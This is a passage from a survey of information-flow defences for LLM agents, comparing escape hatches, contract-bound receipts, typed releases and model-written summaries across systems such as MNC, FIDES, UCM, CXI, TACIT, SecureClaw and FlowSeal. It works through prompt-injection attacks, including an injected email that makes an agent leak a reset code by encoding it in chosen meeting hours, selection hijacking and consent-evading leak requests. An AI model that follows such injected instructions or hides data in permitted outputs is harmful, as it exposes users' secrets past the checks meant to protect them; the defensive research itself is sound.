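The hatch for Tuesday at 3 is wrong if Alice wants something else. In one test from *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, a colleague called Jane is looking for a gap in the user's day, and the user asks the agent to send her "a quick list of today's busy time blocks". Claude Opus 4.7 sent six time blocks without their titles, which included an oncology follow-up, a harassment complaint and a job interview with a competitor. The study's judge recorded a completed task and no leak, but the hatch for Tuesday at 3 would have rejected the message.

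Researchers also disagree on whether the list of times is harmless. *CalBench* (2026), which tests groups of agents that schedule meetings together, measures what agents reveal through availability and separately audits unnecessary details about events. In *PiSAs* (2026), a scheduler has to know that meetings requiring an employee called Eli should not use a room called Delta. A private note gives the reason, a tense argument with leadership there. A policy that releases the room restriction and withholds the note fits that task but would be useless for answering Jane.

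A benchmark can specify what an agent may send by writing a policy for every task. *GapLeak* (2026) does this for agents that fill in web forms, such as job applications, product returns and travel bookings. Before the agent runs, the researchers use an honest version of the form to fix the set of fields it may submit for each pair of task and website. Submitting any other field counts as an unauthorised disclosure. The set of permitted fields is close to a list of escape hatches, and this approach works because the researchers choose the tasks.

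Alice's agent has no such list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps, whose developers know what the app is for and declare its permissions at installation. An agent gets its task from the user in ordinary language, and the policy has to change whenever the task changes during the conversation. Another model could write the policy, but nothing would guarantee that it matches what the user meant. According to the paper, a translation is correct if the user's words and the formal policy agree on every decision. No procedure can check this directly, because the words are ambiguous.

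Dongol's framework uses the plan as the policy instead of requiring a separate one, so it assumes the planner is correct. If the planner misreads "tell her when I'm free" and writes a plan that sends the full calendar with titles, the reference agent also sends the titles, and the result satisfies relative security. Someone still has to decide that a list of times is enough to disclose.

### Receipts that carry their own limits

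In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC), a protocol in which the application declares a release for each kind of task. It is for systems in which several agents work together and one agent knows private facts that the others don't need. Several systems, including the one in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), release values in a fixed format. MNC does too, and it adds limits on what happens to the value afterwards.

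Each release has a contract. In the scheduling example, a worker agent has a user's unavailable times and the reasons for them, and a coordinator needs a meeting time.

| Part of the contract | Scheduling example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | scheduling a meeting |
| Recipient | the coordinator |
| Permitted fields | whether a slot is feasible; the selected slot |
| Lifetime | one turn |
| Forwarding | forbidden |
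| Storage in memory | forbidden |

The application generates a short list of candidate messages, such as the full reason for the user's absence, a redacted summary, a yes-or-no result and a single chosen slot. A validator removes candidates that break the contract or don't give the coordinator enough information to act on. MNC then releases the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk. In the example, this is a receipt, a short typed message that contains the selected slot and nothing about the reason. A monitor checks the contract again whenever an agent tries to forward, log, store or retrieve the receipt. Anything an agent derives from the receipt has the same limits or stricter ones.

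An escape hatch specifies what information may come out, while a contract also covers who receives it, where it may go next and when it expires. But a contract controls what comes out less strictly, because it permits a field called "selected slot" without giving the expression that computes the slot. A faulty candidate generator could choose a morning slot when the reason in the calendar was medical and an afternoon slot otherwise, and the receipt would still have the right field, recipient and purpose. Only the risk estimate could catch this. With a hatch for the first free hour, delimited release would reject that generator, because two calendars with the same free hours would produce different slots if only one had a medical reason. "Minimum necessary" here means the least risky of the sufficient messages that the application listed, and a better message may exist outside that list.

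### Testing the receipts

Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private constraints have to cooperate, on each of three small open models, for a total of 600 runs for each way of controlling messages. They trained or prompted five automated attackers to guess the private fact, first from the public result alone and then with access to the agents' internal messages, tool calls and memory. They measured leakage as the accuracy the best attacker gained from the internal material. A separate experiment kept the released content the same and counted how often a forbidden later use, such as forwarding or storing it, succeeded.

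| Control on messages | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain, in percentage points | Forbidden later uses that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 32.6 | 97.6% |
| Receipts only, no contracts | 52.8% | 3.5 | 95.4% |
| Rewriting the text (semantic declassifier) | 32.5% | 6.3 | 99.9% |
| Monitor only | 40.2% | 24.6 | 0.8% |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 | 0.4% |
| MNC with a cumulative budget | 47.3% | 2.6 | 0.4% |
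| MNC with a budget and a trusted broker | 37.8% | 1.7 | 0.3% |

The results in the two privacy columns have different causes. Short receipts account for nearly all the protection of content, since receipts without contracts did as well as MNC. The monitor accounts for nearly all the control over later use, since the monitor alone did almost as well as MNC.

Xu and colleagues say that when MNC and a text-only declassifier release identical text, they protect the immediate content about equally well, as expected, since the first recipient reads the same words. In the full MAGPIE runs, the declassifier leaked slightly more (2.8 points, 95% interval 0.6 to 5.1). The gap in later use is very large, but a tool that only rewrites text cannot stop anyone from forwarding it. That experiment therefore confirms that the monitor works but gives little evidence of how often real agents would misuse a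 receipt.

The gain in completed tasks might be smaller with a stronger model. The models tested have seven or eight billion parameters and finished barely a third of the tasks when they could share everything. The gain may have come from shorter messages being easier for them to use.

The cumulative budget addresses the problem of 40 emails about 40 hours. MNC estimates how much each new receipt would reveal beyond the earlier ones and refuses any that would push the total over the budget. With a budget of 0.1, agents completed 42.1% of tasks and the best attacker gained 1.2 points. With a budget of 1.0, agents completed 56.7% and the attacker gained 4.8 points. Raising the budget to 2.0 increased leakage again, but agents completed no more tasks. Unlike a differential privacy budget, this one does not bound what an attacker can learn, because it limits a sum of calibrated estimates.

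Some tasks can't be done with a receipt because the recipient needs evidence that comes from the private facts. Xu and colleagues built 400 cases, some of which had no safe receipt. Sharing everything completed 86.5% of them and exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. MNC completed 68.4% and exposed it in 4.2%. Difficult cases could also go to a trusted broker, which does the private computation and returns only an authorised result. This raised completion to 80.4% and cut exposure to 1.6%, but the system sent 41.6% of the cases to the broker. In the MAGPIE runs the broker hurt task performance, since the agents often could not fit its answer into their plans.

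Their attackers read internal messages and ask extra questions, but they do not plant instructions. A stranger's email to Alice's agent could contain planted instructions, and the contract protects her only if that text cannot influence the code that issues contracts and fills in the fields. A small test compared two ways of filling in the fields, using 50 live scenarios from another benchmark. A model that wrote the permitted message itself completed 64% of tasks, and it often failed because it got the format wrong or miscopied a value. When ordinary code assembled the message from the authorised fields, all the tasks were completed. No leak was detected in either case.

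## Typed fields: agent systems that let out only values from a fixed format

The receipts in the previous section worked best when ordinary code filled them in, because each value then had to fit its field. Several agent designs from 2025 and 2026 rely on the same restriction for security. From protected data, they release only a yes or no, an item from a list, a date or number, or a message that somebody has approved.

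An agent system may restrict data because it is secret or because it is untrusted. Releasing part of Alice's secret calendar could tell a stranger too much, while letting part of a stranger's email into the agent's decisions could let the stranger control what the agent does. Information-flow researchers use "declassification" for letting out part of a secret and "endorsement" for treating untrusted data as trusted, but papers on agents sometimes use "declassification" for both. An escape hatch in Sabelfeld and Myers's sense only declassifies. Delimited release limits what an observer learns about high data, but not how low data, such as the email, affects the program.

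*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for agents in which one operation, `endorse`, relaxes the rules about trust, and proves that using it does not weaken the guarantee about secrecy. The paper also offers restricted versions of `endorse`, but gives no formal account of what the restrictions achieve.

### A yes or no from an untrusted email

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a planner from Microsoft that labels all the data an agent handles. Each label records who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source. A summary of two documents may go only to people who may read both, and it is untrusted if either document is. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels against fixed rules. One rule requires that the decision to take a consequential action come from trusted data.

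On its own, this rule would stop most useful work, because once the planner's model reads a stranger's email, every later decision it makes is untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the task requires information from the email, the model queries a second model that has no tools and must answer in a format the planner has chosen.

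Suppose a user asks the agent to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES handles this in five steps:

1. The planner fetches the emails into a variable.
2. It asks the second model whether they contain a meeting request, and permits only yes or no as an answer.
3. It reads the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the second model to put the event's details into another variable.
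5. It creates the event from that variable without reading it.

The second model computes the answer, and software prevents it from producing anything outside the format. FIDES adds the format to the label and ranks formats by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no to a list item to free text. A policy can then let a yes or no from an untrusted email determine whether the agent creates an event, while blocking free text. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

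In this example the release is an endorsement, which lets the stranger's email affect one decision but limits its influence. The stranger can still make the answer "yes" and choose the date and the guests, because those details come from the email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) acknowledges the same gap in a similar design, where an injection in calendar data cannot add steps to the plan but can change the text of an email that the plan sends.

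The same labels could also control secrecy, for example by letting a yes-or-no answer about a confidential document go to a public channel. Costa and colleagues mention both uses and call them "escape hatches". Their hatch is a type, such as yes-or-no, whereas Sabelfeld and Myers's is an expression that computes a particular answer.

FIDES's formal guarantee is also weaker than delimited release. It is explicit secrecy, which Tagged Branch satisfied in the previous section, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secrets that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would essentially forbid an agent that had read a secret from calling any tool with public effects.

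### Counting the bits

As with the partitions in the first section, a release in a format with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits. These limits add up over repeated releases. One value from a list of eight carries at most 3 bits, and twenty carry at most 60, since they have 8²⁰, or 2⁶⁰, possible outcomes.

| Format | Possible values | Most bits in one release | Most bits in 20 releases |
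|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| One item from a list of eight | 8 | 3 | 60 |
| One hour in a 40-hour week | 40 | 5.3 | 106 |
| A date within one year | 365 | 8.5 | 170 |
| A whole number from 0 to 9,999 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 266 |
| 100 characters of keyboard text | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 | 13,140 |

These limits hold even if an attacker controls the model completely, but only if the designer counts everything the observer can see. If the agent may also send nothing, a list of eight allowed values has nine outcomes, and twenty releases can carry 63 bits instead of 60. An agent that chooses when to reply can leak more through the delay.

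Sixty bits is enough to reveal some secrets in full. A random password of eight keyboard characters has about 52 bits, so 18 choices from a list of eight can reveal all of it. Five such choices can reveal a four-digit PIN. A format therefore needs a cap on the number of releases, as password checks do.

### Fixing the format and fixing the function

Suppose Alice's agent may answer strangers only with one of the eight working hours on Tuesday, from 9 o'clock to 4 o'clock. The agent's memory holds a private reset code, 4471. A stranger's email contains an injection that tells the model to write the code in base 8 and send one digit per reply, with 9 o'clock standing for 0, 10 o'clock for 1 and so on. The code in base 8 is 10567, so when the stranger asks five times, the replies are 10, 9, 2, 3 and 4 o'clock.

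Every reply is a valid hour, so it passes the check. The bit count is also correct, since five choices can carry 15 bits and the code needs only 13.3. But the format was meant to convey Alice's availability, and it doesn't require the hour to come from her calendar.

If the escape hatch is the first free hour on Tuesday, it has the same value in two runs that have the same calendar and emails but different codes, 4471 and 9020. The agent's first reply is 10 o'clock in one run and 11 o'clock in the other, because it encodes the first base-8 digit of the code, which is 1 for 4471 and 2 for 9020. Delimited release rejects the agent because the replies differ even though the hatch value is the same. A format check misses the leak because it is applied to one reply at a time, and neither reply looks wrong by itself.

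A fixed format can leave a program much freedom in what it reveals. Suppose a secret h is a whole number from 0 to 7 and a program must answer yes or no. The format permits all 2⁸, or 256, ways to assign an answer to each of the eight values. With `parity(h)` as the only hatch, delimited release permits four: always yes, always no, yes only for even numbers, and yes only for odd numbers. If the program instead chooses its answer from a list of eight items, the format permits it to reveal h exactly.

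A fixed format limits how many groups an observer can sort the secrets into, while an escape hatch specifies the groups. Whether Alice is free at 3 and whether her calendar mentions an oncologist are both yes-or-no questions, so a yes-or-no format lets a model under a stranger's influence answer either one.

A designer can fix both by having ordinary code compute the answer from the original data. That works for free hours, but it is harder for a question such as whether an email contains a meeting request. Nobody has a short expression that computes that answer, so FIDES gives the question to a model.

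### Typed values from untrusted pages and logs

When the source is untrusted rather than secret, the number of bits matters less than what the agent does with them. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes UCM, a system for agents that use websites. UCM hides the parts of a page that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments, and replaces them with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a question about a placeholder and specify the answer's type: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date or a list item. A separate model reads the hidden text and answers, and software rejects any answer that doesn't fit the type.

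Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker who writes the hidden text can make this model return any value of the right type, so the agent must be safe whichever value comes back. Their example of text that cannot get through is "navigate to evil.com". Those 20 characters could be encoded as a 48-digit integer, but the agent has no reason to decode the number and obey it. If the hidden text were secret and an outsider could see the answer, the size of the number would matter a great deal, because a longer number can reveal more of the secret.

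A single permitted value can still do harm when the agent uses it to choose something. For example, a user might ask the agent to close the duplicate issue in a software project, and the agent queries the separate model about each issue in turn. An attacker who writes one of the issues can make the model return yes for it, so that the agent closes the wrong one. Nikolić and colleagues call this selection hijacking and found examples in their tests on the GitLab website. They suggest querying all the candidates in parallel and treating several positive answers as a sign of tampering. Skewing an average of many reviews is harder, because UCM reads each review in a separate call and an attacker has to control a large share of them.

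UCM's guarantee also depends on hiding every untrusted part of the page. Site owners can mark those parts. When they don't, a model can identify them from the page's structure, but in tests it missed some on Booking.com and GitLab.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* describes CXI, a system that checks each untrusted value for the one place where the agent will use it. Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed test, which an attacker may have written, and the agent's model proposes the path of the file to fix. The path stays untrusted until trusted code, called a declassifier, puts it into a standard form and checks it against the project. The declassifier then issues a typed release that can fill only the `file_path` field. The same path cannot select a command, and the word "approved" in the log cannot fill `approval_state`.

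The release gives the log's author limited influence over what the agent does. Despite its name, the declassifier doesn't protect a secret, and the log may be public. It checks that the path is acceptable but doesn't compute which file made the test fail, so someone who controls the log could direct the agent to the wrong file if the policy accepts its path. CXI checks the resulting change separately. Its authorisation for a patch covers the exact effect on one version of the project, so an attacker cannot reuse it elsewhere.

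CXI's evaluation includes a test of a version that checks a value's format but not where the value came from. This version allowed unauthorised actions in all 192 constructed cases. CXI allowed none and still admitted the legitimate calls.

In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), an agent opens a temporary branch to read untrusted data, and fixes the format of the answer before the branch reads anything. The permitted formats include yes or no, whole numbers within a range, and items from a closed list, but not free text or unbounded numbers. According to Kravchenko and colleagues, the format check limits the shape and size of an answer, but a malicious branch can still choose a false one. They write that the check "declassifies nothing". Whoever deploys the system has to decide separately whether to trust the answer and who may see it.

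### Classified values that stay wrapped

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that protects secrecy by a different method. The agent acts by writing short Scala programs, and a compiler checks each one before it runs. When a program reads a secret file, it receives the contents inside a wrapper type called `Classified`. The method `reveal` takes them out, but calling it requires a permission that the agent's code does not have and cannot create.

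The agent can still compute with the contents through another method, `map`, which applies a function to them and returns the result in a new wrapper. The function must be pure, meaning that it cannot write to a file, use the network or affect anything else outside itself. If `f` is an ordinary file, the compiler accepts the first of these lines and rejects the second:

```
secret.map(s => s.length)
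secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })
```

The model that runs the agent writes the function, so an attacker may have influenced it. That does little harm, because the result stays wrapped whatever the function computes. If the program prints a wrapped value, the model receives only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)", while the user's screen shows the contents. A trusted model on the user's computer can also summarise a secret document, and its summary comes back wrapped.

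This design is closer to noninterference than to declassification, since the agent's model is not supposed to learn anything about the secret, so a laundering attack has no permitted release to exploit. The remaining risk is timing, because a function could run longer for some secrets than for others and leak a bit each time. Odersky and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee.

The design suits a user who wants to read the result herself. Alice's agent has to tell a stranger something, so a programmer would need to add a way to release information, such as a trusted operation `isFree(c, hour)` that takes a wrapped calendar and returns an ordinary yes or no. Like an escape hatch, this operation fixes which function of the calendar is released, but the agent can change the calendar first. It could use `map` to overwrite the entry for Tuesday at 3, as in the hospital example in the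 previous section, and then call `isFree` on the result. To prevent this, `isFree` would have to accept only calendars that come straight from the file, not those returned by `map`. Li and Zdancewic's labels deal with the same problem by changing after each computation.

### Approving one exact message

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for long-running agents that acquire new tools as they go. The runtime labels data by sensitivity and sets a maximum sensitivity for each recipient. Some recipients may receive sensitive data only if a person approves the exact release.

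The approval covers one message to one recipient. It records a digest of the message, the versions and labels of its source data, and a deadline. If the message or its sources change, the approval no longer applies. The agent can use it only once and can't pass it to another agent. If a crash makes it unclear whether the message was sent, the approval counts as used and the runtime does not send the message again.

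This release affects only secrecy. The source keeps its label, so the next message needs its own check. A separate rule sets a minimum level of trust for the data that some actions depend on, and it applies even with a trusted recipient or an approval. Zhang reserves "declassification" for a permanent change to the label, which requires a special permission that the runtime's ordinary tools for the model cannot request.

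Approving an exact message is stricter than fixing its format, but it still doesn't fix the function that produced the message. Suppose Alice has four free hours on Tuesday and approves the reply "2 o'clock works". The reply is true, but the model could have offered any of the four hours, and an injection could have made its choice depend on the reset code. Each such reply can leak two bits, so seven are enough to leak a four-digit code. To detect the leak, Alice would have to know what the agent would have written if the code had been different. Requiring the agent to always offer the first free hour removes the choice.

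### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

The six systems ran on different tasks against different attacks, so the rows of this table do not rank them.

| System | Main test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks | 0, against 152 for a basic agent without policies | about 50%, against 84% for the basic agent |
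| UCM | ten purpose-built websites and GitLab; strengthened attacks from the WASP benchmark | 0% | close to an undefended agent |
| CXI | 400 coding episodes | no unauthorised action observed | 58% |
| APPA | AgentThreatBench and Bench-Corp, 1,320 episodes | 0 | 64–77% and 87–91% |
| TACIT | 131 trials on each of two models | 0 | 99.2% and 90.0% |
| Agent libOS | 33 tasks | 0 of 119 attempted effects unauthorised | 33 of 33 |

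The FIDES result provides little evidence about typed answers. Costa and colleagues left the format restriction out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. The labels, policies and hidden variables stopped the attacks. The completion rates in the table are averages over AgentDojo's four settings, with GPT-4o and no attack. Under the same policies, the basic agent completed about 42% of tasks. FIDES's advantage over the basic agent was 8 points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

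UCM's results are more relevant to typed answers, because half the tasks on the purpose-built sites required information from hidden text. UCM's agents did about as well on these tasks as undefended agents, at up to 1.84 times the cost. Some GitLab tasks needed free text, such as the feature that an issue requests. UCM matched the undefended agent on GitLab only when users could approve text before the agent read it, which makes its security depend on users rejecting malicious text.

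In CXI's coding test, 231 of the 400 episodes ended in a safe, completed task. Of the others, 73 failed because the software could not parse the model's output, 61 because no authorisation covered the proposed change, and 35 because the authorised change did not solve the task.

APPA's comparison with FIDES needs some care, because Kravchenko and colleagues set up the two configurations modelled on FIDES themselves, and the policies left out several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests. Those configurations let through 26% to 35% of the attacks on Bench-Corp. Comparing APPA with and without temporary branches is more useful. With one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks. Without temporary branches it completed 56.5%, and still no attack succeeded.

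TACIT's wrapper mattered most with the weaker model, MiniMax M2.5. Without the wrapper, MiniMax leaked no secrets in 91.6% of trials, compared with 98.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of 11 trials where the user asked for them directly or under false pretences. The test checked the agent's output for secret content, so it could miss a reset code sent as five meeting times, though TACIT itself would keep the code wrapped.

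The Agent libOS figures come from tests of the whole runtime. A separate evaluation with a real model had 42 runs. All 12 runs of its standard workflows were safe and successful. Zhang says the numbers describe that one configuration.

These systems endorse some untrusted values because agents that refuse them all complete fewer tasks. In Girrens and Wang (2026, *SPA*), the agent writes its whole plan before it reads any outside data, and a checker rejects any plan in which untrusted data reaches an action that requires trusted data. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the checks cut task completion from 53% to 29%. Most of the loss came from ordinary requests in which the agent had to act on something it had read, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

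## Free-text summaries: whether a model-written summary can be a declared release

Typed fields suit a meeting time or an invoice total, but people also want agents to write prose. Suppose Alice goes on leave and sets a one-sentence policy that lets her agent send a colleague, Omar, a summary of her inbox. The inbox holds questions from clients, a letter from a hospital, a reset code for her bank account and an email from a stranger.

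The payroll office's average works as a policy because it is one fixed function of the original data, its partition is known, and an attacker gains nothing by rearranging the data first. Alice's sentence can serve as an escape hatch only if it has the same properties.

### Four requirements for a summary

Alice's sentence does not name a function, because the text depends on which model, prompt and length limit her software might use. Even if she named one model and one prompt, the text would still vary, because models usually pick each word at random from the likely ones. Setting the temperature to 0 switches off this random choice, but it does not guarantee identical text when a provider runs the model on its own machines. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran an agent three times on the same 144 banking tasks at temperature 0, and it completed 56.3%, 52.1% and 51.4% of them.

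Suppose the provider solved that problem, so that `summary(x, m)` always gave the same text for the same private mail x and the same email m from the stranger. Alice could then declare the summary itself as the hatch:

`out := declassify(summary(x, m), low)`

Delimited release accepts this program whatever the model writes, even a word-for-word copy of the hospital letter, because the program outputs only its escape hatch. The average salary passes for the same reason, but a reviewer knows what an average reveals. Alice can't infer anything from the summary program's acceptance about what Omar can learn.

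The second requirement, original data, is the easiest to meet. Trusted code can read the mailbox and pass it to a model that has no tools and sees nothing else. The agent then cannot paste another secret into a draft and have the model "summarise" it, which would repeat the salary attack. This does not protect the reset code, which arrived by email and is therefore part of the original data.

The third requirement is a known partition, which a model-written summary lacks because nobody can list which inboxes lead to which text. Omar reads "Three clients are waiting for replies" and cannot tell whether the model would have written "Three clients need answers" if the hospital letter had not been there. If the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible 100-token summaries. Such a summary can carry up to about 1,560 bits, compared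 with 5.3 bits for an hour in a 40-hour week, though few summaries come near that limit.

The last requirement fails because the stranger's email is part of the input. With the hatch `free(c, slot(m))`, the stranger chooses the hour but always gets a yes or no about that hour. When a model writes the summary, the stranger's words can change which function the model computes, so each email m has its own partition. An ordinary email may leave all possible reset codes in one group, while an email with an injection may put each code in its own group. A policy has to hold for every email that anyone could send, including those with injections.

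### Comparing distributions of summaries

Delimited release compares two results, but a random summariser can produce many summaries of the same inbox, each with its own probability. Comparing only which summaries are possible doesn't work, because a model gives almost every text some tiny probability unless the provider cuts off unlikely words. Under that comparison, two inboxes would count as the same even if one led to the word "hospital" nine times in ten and the other once in a trillion.

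The definition has to compare probabilities instead. Let P and Q be the distributions of summaries for two inboxes. The total variation distance between them is:

Δ(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(t) − Q(t)|, summed over all texts t.

Δ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. An observer guessing which of two equally likely inboxes produced a text is right with probability at most ½ + Δ/2.

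Write S(x, m) for the distribution of summaries, and let h be a fact that Alice has declared, such as the number of clients waiting for a reply. Delimited release then becomes:

For all x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′), and for every m, Δ(S(x, m), S(x′, m)) ≤ η.

The policy allows a difference of up to η, so η = 0 requires identical distributions. The inequality must hold for every m, which accounts for the stranger's influence. With ε = 0 and δ = η, Dwork and Roth's condition for differential privacy is the same inequality, applied to datasets that differ in one person's record instead of inboxes that agree on a declared fact.

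Suppose two inboxes each have three waiting clients. One also contains a letter from a hospital, and the other contains a letter from a dentist.

| End of the summary | Probability, hospital letter | Probability, dentist's letter |
|---|---|---|
| "and one letter" | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| "and one medical letter" | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "and one hospital letter" | 0.1 | 0 |

The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so Δ is 0.2, and Omar's best guess is right at most 60% of the time. That figure is an average over all the texts, and if the third one appears, he knows for certain. He could also ask repeatedly. With 20 independent summaries of the inbox that has the hospital letter, the chance that "hospital" appears at least once is about 88%. In the worst case, the distances from repeated releases add up, so with Δ = 0.2 the bound reaches 1 after five summaries and is then useless.

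Whoever runs the model can estimate Δ for one pair of inboxes by generating summaries of the first inbox and comparing the probability the model gives each summary under the first inbox with its probability under the second. But a policy needs a bound that holds for every pair of inboxes and every email a stranger might write, and sampling can't provide that.

### SecureClaw's summaries by fixed rule

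Ma and Schmid have ordinary code write the summary, which lets them measure distances exactly. Their system, SecureClaw, assumes an attacker fully controls the agent's model and the software that runs it. When a tool returns private data, a trusted component called the gateway stores the data and gives the agent a reference ID and a short summary. An invoice might become the ID INV_42 and the text "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". The agent can ask to email INV_42 to an approver, but it can't turn the ID back into the invoice. Another trusted component sends the email only if the request exactly matches what a policy engine approved.

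In this design the observer is the agent itself. Ma and Schmid call the summary an explicit declassification because anything the agent's model sees may later turn up in a message. The rules for writing it are fixed:

- Keep at most eight fields or items from each list or record.
- Cut each text field at 512 characters.
- Replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with placeholders such as EMAIL_REF_3.
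- Remove a configured set of suspicious markers and tags.

Even capped at 512 keyboard characters, a field can carry about 3,360 bits, more than twice the ceiling for the 100-token summary. But the model has no choice about what fills those characters, because the code releases the first 512 characters of the hospital letter and leaves the rest in the store. A stranger's email can take up one of the eight places in a list, but it cannot change the rule for what is released.

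The theorem about these summaries describes a game. For each of m reads, there is a pair of possible secrets, and a single hidden coin toss determines whether the attacker sees summaries of the first secret in every pair or of the second. The attacker's advantage is the largest gap between how often they answer "second" in one case and in the other. An advantage of 0 means pure guessing and 1 means certainty. Ma and Schmid prove that:

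advantage ≤ min(1, Δ₁ + … + Δₘ) + 2 · (min(1, g·N/2^κ) + ε)

Here Δᵢ is the distance between the two summaries in pair i. The second part covers an attacker who makes g guesses at a reference ID to obtain the stored data, when there are N valid IDs of κ bits each. For a million guesses, a thousand valid IDs and κ = 128, the fraction is about 3 in 10³⁰. The term ε allows for generating the IDs with a keyed function, and it is 0 if they are truly random.

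The proof replaces the first summary in each pair with the second, one read at a time. Each replacement changes the attacker's chances by at most the Δ for that read, so the total change is at most the sum of these Δs. This requires each summary to be independent of earlier secrets. SecureClaw therefore restarts its placeholder numbering at every read, because numbers that carried over could depend on what earlier messages contained.

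### Measuring Δ, and what Δ = 1 leaves

A summariser that follows fixed rules always gives the same text for the same data, so the distance between two summaries is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ. A distance of 0 therefore means that the two secrets are in the same group, as defined for escape hatches, and a table of distances shows part of how the summariser partitions the secrets. Ma and Schmid tested 122 pairs in 19 categories, with the two members of each pair differing in exactly one sensitive place.

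| Where the two secrets differ | Pairs | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Senders, account numbers, web addresses, participants and other identifiers (nine categories) | 55 | 0 |
| Text or items beyond the caps, or inside material that the rules remove (five categories) | 32 | 0 |
| Body text within the first 512 characters | 12 | 1 |
| Subject line | 6 | 1 |
| One of the first eight items in a list | 8 | 1 |
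| Name of the other party to a payment, in plain text | 6 | 1 |
| Identifiers too malformed for the rules to recognise | 3 | 1 |

The average is 0.287, or 35 of 122 pairs. A test with more body text would have given a higher figure. Ma and Schmid warn against using the average in place of the sum in the theorem.

A single read with Δ = 1 raises the bound to 1, so the theorem no longer limits what the attacker learns about that pair. Such a read may still reveal only part of the secret. For example, releasing the parity of h also gives Δ = 1 for the secrets 2 and 3, but reveals only one bit. For body text, however, the summary is the text itself, so the agent's model sees the opening of the hospital letter in full.

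According to Ma and Schmid, the agent in that case still can't carry out an action that the policy engine has not approved. The messages it exchanges with other agents and the memory it shares with them can still contain only what a summary has already released. Each authorised read still yields one summary within the caps, and the rest of the hospital letter stays in the store.

The paper also shows that processing a summary without using further information about the secret can only keep Δ the same or reduce it. Under Alice's policy, a model given only a summary produced by a fixed rule may therefore turn it into readable prose for Omar without revealing more than the rule already did. An injection in the released text could make the prose wrong or silly, but it could not reveal the second page of the letter. Urania relies on the same fact, since its writer model sees only keywords chosen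 with noise.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini on AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems, SecureClaw leaked private data in 16 of 496 attacked scenarios, while an agent with no defence leaked it in 466. Of the 16 leaks, 15 were in the final answer, one was in a message between agents and none was in shared memory. SecureClaw completed 74.6% of the attacked tasks and 77.0% of the harmless ones. Ma and Schmid ran all their benchmarks with the summaries switched on because many tasks require the agent to read natural language. They have a stronger theorem for agents that receive only reference IDs, but no benchmark result for that version.

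The gateway also has to identify which fields are private. When Ma and Schmid made it miss 1% of them at random, private values leaked in 18 of the 496 attacked scenarios. When it missed 20%, they leaked in 85. A detector given only field names, types and the privacy instruction found 99.2% of private fields, but it found all of them in only 879 of 996 tasks. Marking harmless fields as private did little harm, so a gateway that treats doubtful fields as private is the better choice.

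### A separate model as the judge

Code cannot shorten a client's rambling complaint to its main point, so other designs keep the model-written text and add a second model to check it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, FlowSeal, which protects an agent's records about one person from other people who ask for them.

Earlier defences put privacy rules in the agent's prompt and rely on its model to decide whether a request triggers them. Shim and colleagues tested three kinds of request that look like ordinary shared work and contain no injection. In one, the agent reveals which records are true by what it leaves unchanged in a document, without writing a sensitive word. Across the three kinds, an agent whose prompt included a careful procedure for checking consent leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items.

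FlowSeal runs the check outside the agent's control. Software labels each record with its owner, based on information such as email senders and access lists, and tracks which records the agent has read. It intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If the recipient is not authorised, a separate model receives only the relevant records and the proposed text, and returns SAFE or BLOCKED with no explanation.

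Shim and colleagues prove that no text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. This holds by design because every outgoing text passes through the check, and text written after the agent reads a record inherits that record's label. The proof guarantees that the check takes place, but the checker's accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

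The next table shows what happened when Shim and colleagues removed parts of FlowSeal. The leakage figures are for the attack that presents the request as work on a shared page.

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interception of calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

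The model's judgement is worth including because without it the system must either block everything and complete nothing, or let through a quarter of the sensitive items. The complete system leaked at most 3.3% across all the simulated attacks.

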